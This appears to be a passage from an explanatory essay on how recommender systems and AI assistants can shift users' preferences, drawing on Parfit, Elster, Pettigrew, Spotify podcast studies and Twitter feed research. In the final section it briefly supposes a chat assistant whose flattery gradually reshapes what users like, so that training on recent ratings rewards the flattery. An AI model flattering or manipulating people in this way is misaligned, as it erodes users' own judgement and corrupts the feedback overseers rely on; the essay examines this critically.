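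Some desires apply only for as long as the person has them. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like it then. Most musical tastes are probably of this kind. Priya wanted to avoid opera only as long as she disliked it, so her old dislike is no reason to stop playing her opera now. It does count against the months of opera she sat through before she liked it.

Ideals differ from other desires because they rest on judgements about what is worth wanting. Parfit uses an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man who values risk and strong emotions expects to value security and status in twenty years. The argument is that he should give priority to his present ideals, because people cannot rationally give equal weight to what they now believe to be worthless. One reply is that it's arrogant to assume that his present self is right. Parfit answers that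 this doubt, if taken seriously, would support giving weight to the ideals of everyone who is equally likely to be right, not just to the young man's own future ideals.

It matters what the app changed. Suppose Priya avoided opera because she wanted her subscription money to go to small bands. If a year of recommendations weakened that commitment, the app changed more than her taste in music. She might have rethought the ideal, or just forgotten about it.

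Parfit also describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that will transfer the land and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it. In middle age, he asks. Parfit says she may see the man asking as a later self, who can't release her from a promise she made to the young man she married. This is his reply to the objection that she is no longer bound, because a person of sound mind can release others from promises they made to him.

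The philosopher Korsgaard replies to Parfit that a person's unity doesn't depend on a deep metaphysical fact. Anyone who has to choose among her desires must do so on a principle she regards as her own, and this makes her one agent for practical purposes. On that view, the middle-aged man can't just disown his earlier commitments, but he can revise them.

An app can handle most requests without a theory of successive selves. Parfit notes that if a smoker asks a friend never to give her cigarettes, the friend may refuse her later pleas because addiction clouds judgement. An app could likewise keep autoplay off after midnight because a user asked it to, even if she wants another song at 1 a.m. If she calmly changes the setting at lunchtime, the app should accept the change.

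### Tastes that adapt to the catalogue

Priya's taste could also have changed because she could no longer get music she liked. Suppose the metal labels withdrew their music from the app, and after a few months she no longer missed it. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster's essay *Sour grapes* (online edition, 2010) asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if people tend to fit their wants to what they can get.

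The argument is that people may want something only because a better option was missing, and that satisfying such a want can't justify the lack of that option. Elster argues in *Sour Grapes*, a book on the same theme, that the aim of satisfying desires then fails in two ways. If people could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them, so the aim would give no guidance. Satisfying an adapted desire also isn't good enough, because the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour would still have been better off with them. Likewise, the choices of listeners who have adapted to a narrow range of music can't show what they are missing.

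Asking people might not reveal that their preferences have adapted. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, from LibreTexts, explains that on Elster's account people adapt without being aware of it, to escape the discomfort of wanting what they can't have.

The reply is that adapting to circumstances is often sensible. A singer whose voice deepens may learn to love different roles that are just as good. A taste can be worthwhile even if a limit helped to produce it. To find out whether Priya lost anything because of the limit, the app could make metal available to her again. But seeing whether she goes back to it wouldn't be enough, because someone who has talked herself out of wanting something may leave it alone even when she can have it. Researchers would have to get her to listen to metal again and ask how much she enjoyed it.

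### Choosing for someone who does not exist yet

Governments face a similar problem when they nudge people, which means presenting options so that people are more likely to choose one, without removing the others. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and time to reflect. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses an objection by the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself that some experiences change what a person values, so a nudge can create the approval that then justifies it.

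In Pettigrew's example, someone prefers to remain child-free but knows that if he adopted a child, he would love the child and prefer being a parent. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad afterwards and the nudge would pass the test. That seems wrong, because the nudge led him to something he didn't want and changed what he wanted. An app that gave Priya a year of opera she hadn't asked for would pass for the same reason.

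An obvious repair is to ask people before the nudge as well as after it, but Pettigrew argues that this still fails. His own approach is to combine the values of the different selves. A person facing such a choice, writes Pettigrew, in *Choosing for changing selves I*, should treat herself as a collective whose members have different values. In a simple version, the value of an option is

value = (1 − w) × score by the old taste + w × score by the new taste

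where w is the weight of the new taste. With Priya's numbers, a year of opera is worth −5(1 − w) + 8w and a year of metal is worth 5(1 − w) + 2w. Opera comes out ahead if the new taste gets more than 62.5% of the weight.

According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul argued in 2014 that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self, because people choose by their values and such a decision replaces those values, so neither the old nor the new ones have clear authority. Pettigrew replies that a decision can give weight to both the old values and the new.

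The weights are the weak point of that reply. Carroll and colleagues warn that people who reset them at every decision may make inconsistent plans. Suppose Priya gives her future taste 70% of the weight in January and starts listening to opera. In March she still dislikes it, lowers the weight to 50% and gives up. She has gone through the unpleasant months without getting the later enjoyment. A company that chooses the weights can also set them to favour whichever taste earns more, so Pettigrew's approach is easier to defend when Priya sets them herself.

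### What a person would have liked without the system

Several of the eight rules depend on the preferences someone would have had without the system. For fashion, there may be no single answer to what those preferences would have been. This is an inference from the fashion models, and Carroll and colleagues do not make the argument.

Suppose Maya enjoys bossa nova as long as fewer than three of her ten friends play it. Her friends' apps recommend it, and six friends take it up. If engineers turn off recommendations for Maya alone, her friends still play it and she dislikes it. If they turn off recommendations for everyone, only one friend plays it and she enjoys it. A company would normally run the first test, but in that test the system still influences Maya's taste through her friends.

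Turning the recommender off for everyone doesn't reveal an independent taste either, since what Maya likes would still depend on what her friends happened to play. There may also be more than one possible result. If she and Jonas each most enjoy whatever the other is playing, they might both settle on folk or both on jazz, and a chance remark could determine which.

The natural-course rule handles uncertainty by averaging over the preferences a person might have had, which can lead to an odd choice. Suppose Maya would give folk 10 points and jazz 0 if folk had caught on, and the reverse if jazz had. If the two outcomes are equally likely, each style averages 5. The rule would therefore choose a folk-jazz fusion that she would give 6 points in either case, even though it would never be her first choice.

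As with homogenization, the answer also depends on what replaces the recommender. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is hard to define. In their clickbait example, they use what a recommender driven by upvotes would show, and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. A company can still use a stated baseline to measure how much a new algorithm changes people's listening, but not to establish what Maya really likes.

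### A teacher, a DJ and an autoplay feed

Changing someone's preferences isn't always wrong. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out that schools openly try to teach fairness and tolerance, and that public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on training AI with people's moral judgements, concludes that telling legitimate changes of preference from illegitimate ones requires knowing what caused them.

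Four features are often thought to separate education from manipulation: whether the person is aware of the influence, whether she endorses it on reflection, what means it uses, and whether she can leave. Priya could have come to opera through an evening class, a radio DJ, or an autoplay feed.

| | Teacher | DJ | Autoplay feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | She knows that the course is meant to change how she hears opera | She knows that someone picks the records, but perhaps not why | She knows that software picks the songs, but rarely what it aims for |
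| Endorsement | Before and after | Mostly after | Mostly after |
| Means | Explanation and repeated listening | Enthusiasm, surprise and repetition | Order, repetition and a default that keeps playing |
| Leaving | Easy from an evening class | Easy | Easy to stop, harder to take her history elsewhere |

Judging influence by whether people are aware of it favours the teacher and counts against a DJ who secretly takes money from a record company, since the DJ's influence depends on listeners not knowing about the payment. But people can know that an advert is trying to sell them something and still buy the product against their better judgement. Children also often pick up a love of music at home without anyone announcing a plan, and that doesn't make their parents manipulators.

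Approving of a change afterwards is weak evidence for any of the three. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. The student's approval is stronger evidence because she also agreed beforehand. For the feed, it would help to ask Priya whether she is still glad once she knows how it changed her taste and what the company gained. She may well be if it played opera because it predicted that she would learn to enjoy it, but less so if it played opera because the licences were cheap. Asking Bob a similar question would not work, because he might dismiss the explanation as part of the conspiracy.

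The teacher and the feed seem to use different methods, though the methods overlap. A teacher can point out that a melody from the first act returns in the last, so that Priya hears something she had missed, whereas the feed relies on her not getting up to change the track. Teachers also use repetition, however, and a DJ may explain nothing. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea that moral education shapes desire through habit back to Aristotle.

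The same technique can also serve different purposes. Pettigrew describes a library café that lists its healthy dishes first, for customers who want to be healthy but give in to temptation. The order of a home page could help Priya explore music she has asked to explore, or keep her listening when she meant to go to bed. Her own aims are a better basis for judging that order than the technique is.

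Priya can switch the DJ off in a second, which counts in the DJ's favour. Yet few people would call a school music lesson manipulation just because the children can't walk out. Being able to stop the opera also protects Priya much better in the first month than after a year, when her taste may have changed so much that she no longer wants to stop it.

The feed does worst on these tests largely because of how companies run it. The company could have told Priya in January that it planned to play her some opera and why, kept her metal easy to find, and asked her in February whether to continue. She would then have had about as much say as a student in the evening class, and much more than the listeners of a DJ with a secret sponsor.

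## What can be learned when tastes keep moving

Maya liked bossa nova last year, likes fado now, and may like neither by next spring. A recommender would do better to learn something that lasts longer than her tastes and that its recommendations can't easily change.

### What might stay the same

A recommender might be able to learn a person's motive, the more lasting want behind a taste. In the leader and follower example, predictions based on what each group wanted kept working when predictions based on past choices failed. But motives change too. A fifteen-year-old girl who plays whatever her classmates play may not care at thirty what anyone else listens to. A feed might even change a motive itself, for example by showing play counts beside every song and making people care more about fitting in.

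The way a person's liking changes with exposure might also be stable. Suppose Priya enjoys a new style most after about twenty hours of listening and is tired of it after sixty. An app could use this pattern to plan ahead, even for styles she has never heard. But if she takes up the piano, she may start to follow complicated music sooner, and the old pattern will no longer fit. The pattern may also differ between styles, in which case an app that learned it from fado couldn't apply it to opera.

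Judgements that people still accept after thinking about their reasons might last longer than either. Priya's view that her subscription should support small bands is one example. But even serious judgements are unsteady. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people completed three to five sessions in which they chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Six of the cases came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the same case about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult.

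Some of this was probably carelessness. But many participants also relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or grown tired, and the researchers couldn't tell which from the choices alone.

Perhaps none of these lasts. A system could then predict next week's listening well and still learn nothing that will still be true next year. But it only needs something that changes more slowly than tastes do, and some evidence that its own recommendations are not causing the change.

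### Two listeners with the same log

Choice records alone often can't show whether a recommender has changed someone's tastes. Suppose an app recommends bossa nova in January, fado in February and samba in March to both Maya and Jonas, and they play the same 20 tracks each month. Maya has always wanted novelty, and she plays each style because it is new to her. Jonas doesn't seek novelty, but he quickly grows fond of whatever he hears often. Their logs are identical, even though the app has changed Jonas's tastes and left Maya's motive as it was.

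The app played each style often while it was new, so the records fit a listener who plays whatever is new and one who plays whatever the app has been playing equally well. Another year of the same treatment wouldn't separate the two explanations. A model that inferred in March that Jonas and Maya both like samba would be right about Jonas for as long as the app kept playing it, but Maya would soon move on.

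The engineers can tell them apart by randomizing what each listener hears. They take two styles that neither listener has heard, tango and flamenco, and toss a coin for each listener to decide which style the app will play for a month. They then offer both listeners new, unlabeled tracks in both styles, in random order.

| | Chooses after a month of tango | Chooses after a month of flamenco |
|---|---|---|
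| Maya, who wants novelty | Mostly flamenco | Mostly tango |
| Jonas, who grows fond of what he hears | Mostly tango | Mostly flamenco |

One coin toss isn't enough to show that exposure changed Jonas's taste, since he might have preferred the style that came up anyway. If exposure made no difference, he would favour the style chosen by coin toss half the time, and the chance of his doing so for five pairs of styles in a row would be 1 in 32.

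The test doesn't show where Maya's wish for novelty came from. If she had used the app for years, its constant changes might have led her to expect something new. To find out, researchers would have to spend a year giving some people constant change and others the same few styles, then offer both groups the same choice. They would also need Jonas's ratings of the tracks, since he may choose out of habit.

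### Following tastes as they move

Engineers can also try to predict how tastes will change. Many systems use calibration, which keeps the mix of recommendations close to the mix of a person's past choices. Someone who has watched two comedies for every drama gets recommendations in about the same ratio, so dramas don't disappear from her page. The usual version assumes that her future mix will resemble her past one.

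In *Rabbit Holes and Taste Distortion*, Zhao, Zhu and Caverlee (2021) calibrated recommendations to a forecast of each person's tastes. They used three sets of film records, the largest covering 138,493 people, and divided each person's history into stages of four or eight films. They then used a neural network to predict the mix of genres in the next stage from the mix in the last few. Its forecasts were over 30% closer to the actual mix than the person's full history was, and over 40% closer than the most recent stage. The most recent stage alone was therefore a worse guide than the full history, perhaps because four films are too few to show a person's tastes.

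The method assumes that people's recorded activity reflects their tastes. Two of the three datasets come from MovieLens, which logs when people rate a film, not when they watch it, so a run of horror films may only mean that the site listed them together. If recommendations are pushing someone towards horror, an accurate forecast will include that influence, and the calibrated system will then add to it. A model could separate a person's taste from the influence of recommendations only if it also took past recommendations as an input and some of those had been random. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of 53 papers, finds little research on calibration that follows recent changes in taste.

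Some apparent changes of taste are only changes of situation. Jonas may want news on the train and folk music at dinner every day for years. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify balances music and podcasts on its home page according to the time, the day, the device and past listening. The system learns which mix works in each situation, and 1.5% of the time it tries a random one.

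In a live test, people played the podcasts they were shown at a 36.6% higher rate with the new system than with calibration to the last 90 days of listening, and total listening time was 1.28% higher. Spotify adopted the system in March 2025. The system counts a page as a success if the person plays anything on it, which Feijer and colleagues acknowledge is a short-term measure. The random trials worked better when they stayed near a person's usual mix, but trials that stay near it provide little information about what that person might come to like.

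### Waiting longer before judging

Knight recommends judging recommendations over longer periods, and Spotify has done this with podcasts. Its older method picked the show that a person was most likely to try. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, use a different score:

score = chance of trying the show × (1 + expected number of return days)

Return days are the days in the next two months when the person plays the show again. Suppose Priya has a 20% chance of trying a celebrity podcast, which she would return to on two days, and a 10% chance of trying a history podcast, which she would return to on nine. The celebrity podcast scores 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 0.6 and the history podcast scores 0.1 × (1 + 9) = 1.0, so the system recommends the history podcast even though she is half as likely to try it.

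In a week-long test in 12 markets, each user got one recommendation and the researchers tracked the results for 60 days. For 37% of users, all the methods under test chose the same show. Among the rest, the new score led to 81% more minutes with the recommended show and 32% more days of listening to it, although fewer people tried it. A second test used a whole row of recommendations and ran for nine weeks. In the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher than in the comparison group. The gain took weeks to build, so a short test would have understated it.

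Maystre and colleagues count only returns to the recommended show because everything else a person plays in two months would obscure the effect of one recommendation. When they used total podcast listening instead, they couldn't distinguish the old method from the new one even with 2.56 million observations. They estimate that using total listening would require over 120,000 times as much data as counting returns to the show.

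Narrowing the measure makes long-term learning practical, but it leaves things out. If the history podcast displaces music that Priya valued more, the podcast's score for her doesn't fall. She may also keep returning to it out of routine. And the system gets credit for repeat listening whether it found a show she would already have loved or gradually made her want one. Penalties on preference shifts address this last problem.

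Waiting for long-term results also slows learning, since a podcast released last week has no two-month record. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Impatient Bandits* that most research on long-term effects assumes there is enough data to estimate them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looks for behaviour within a single visit that predicts whether people will come back. This gives engineers an answer sooner, but the behaviour may not cause the return, because people who were going to come back anyway may behave differently during a visit.

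### Exploring on purpose

*Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues, 2026) describes GLIDE, Spotify's newer podcast recommender, which is built on a small language model. Engineers can tell it to suggest either shows a listener has played but doesn't regularly follow, or shows the listener has never played. In training, the engineers give extra weight to plays that began with randomized or exploratory placements, because earlier recommendations had less influence on these. They also limit how many examples can come from any one popular episode.

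A 21-day test on podcast listeners in English-speaking markets added GLIDE's suggestions to those of the existing system for a randomly chosen group. That group and the control group each saw about 20 million recommendations. With GLIDE, people streamed 5.4% more from shows they had played for less than ten minutes in the past 28 days. Within that category, streams of shows that were new to them rose by 14.3%. Overall engagement and satisfaction did not fall.

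D'Amico and colleagues interpret better predictions for unfamiliar shows as a sign that people's tastes are expanding. But a listener might play a new history podcast because he has liked history for years, and three weeks of streams can't show whether he came to like anything new. The researchers leave better long-term evaluation to future work. Their recommender, GLIDE, also receives a summary of each listener's long-term preferences. They describe these preferences as stable, although earlier recommendations will have influenced them.

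The right amount of exploration also varies between people. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) uses film and music records to estimate when more exploration stops helping each person. In the film data, people with short histories tended to reach that point early. A system may therefore have the least room to experiment with new users, even though it knows less about their tastes than about anyone else's.

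### When people watch more than they want

All of these methods learn from behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that behaviour can mislead a company even if it only wants to make people happy and their tastes never change. For example, a guest who empties a bowl of crisps may be hoping that the host will move the bowl rather than refill it.

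In their model, a person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, the impulsive self may carry on without thinking, and the reflective self decides only if it doesn't. If the person visits at all, then on average

utility = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

Here v is the value of a video while the viewer still wants to watch, and W is the value of whatever else she could be doing. q is the chance that she still wants more after a video, and p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, is the chance that a video tempts her straight into the next one. Three invented feeds, with v = 2 and W = 1, show what can go wrong.

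| | q | p | Videos watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Feed B | 0.83 | 0.80 | 10 | 2 |
| Feed C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |

A company that measures only how much people watch can't tell Feed A from Feed B, and it will prefer Feed C to both. If the company makes Feed C slightly more tempting, raising p above about 0.91, a visit is no longer worth making, and the person quits even though she seemed more engaged than ever.

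A survey can help by asking people how many videos they had wanted to watch. People using Feed B would say about six, so the four extra videos they watched measure the feed's moreishness. Companies collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, but they may need only enough to find out whether longer visits leave people more satisfied. If longer visits do, watching time is a reasonable guide for that feed.

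Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones and assume that both those preferences and the content stay fixed. So their method could show that Maya watched more than she wanted to, but not whether a year of recommendations had changed how much she wanted to watch.

### Asking people who already use the feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what people say they want with what an engagement-based feed would give them. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users saw both sets mixed and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

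In one study, Twitter users rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also contained more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so for political tweets, time spent was a poor measure of what people said they wanted.

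Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the tweets by each user's answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and about as many of its political tweets were hostile to that side as in the algorithm's feed. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a larger pool might have given a different result.

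The feed may also have shaped the answers. If months of angry posts had made someone enjoy them, she would say she wanted more, and a system trained on surveys would show her more. Comparison with a chronological feed doesn't fully remove this influence, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Researchers could measure the influence with a version of the jazz test, giving randomly chosen people a chronological feed for six months and then asking everyone to judge the same unfamiliar posts.

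### Requests and settings

A user control lets a person say what she wants before the feed offers her anything. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a way to steer a recommender with requests in ordinary language. Maya could ask for more fado this month, and the app could store her request separately from her plays. But she can't ask for a style she has never heard of, and a year of recommendations may have shaped her request. Milli and colleagues add that platforms rarely receive explicit preferences, whether through surveys or controls such as a "do not recommend" button.

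Some services let people add reminders to take a break. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a break works like a video that has little value or temptation and doesn't satisfy the wish to watch. If one item in ten were a break with no value or temptation, utility would rise from 2 to about 2.8 on Feed B but fall from 10 to about 8.9 on Feed A. This difference is a good reason to make breaks optional, though the people who would benefit most may not realise they need them.

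### Language models trained on old ratings

Developers of chat assistants face the same problem when they train models on people's ratings of answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people's preferences drift constantly with experience. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that the standard method still assumes that preferences are stable and that people can judge an answer immediately. Someone who gets advice about changing jobs may rate it highly that evening and, six months later, regret having followed it.

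One way to handle changing tastes is to give recent ratings more weight. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a method by Son and colleagues that reduces the weight of older ratings exponentially. If a rating lost 10% of its weight each month, a year-old one would count for 28% as much as a new one. This makes sense if people have changed their minds for good reasons. But if an assistant's flattery has gradually changed what they like, the method gives the most weight to the ratings the flattery has affected most.

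The kidney study measured how much harder unsteady people are to predict. The researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's choices. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and decision rules both changed a lot than for the steadiest group. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together had a gap of 5 points, but it was less accurate for all groups. For the least steady people, networks trained on one session also tended to become less accurate as they predicted later choices.

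*Moral Change or Noise?* recommends collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. If someone changes her answer and explains that a patient's past drinking should no longer count, developers have grounds to update the model, but if she says she was tired, they should probably keep her earlier answer. However, people don't always know why they changed their minds, and they may be least able to say when they were influenced by an assistant they talk to every day.
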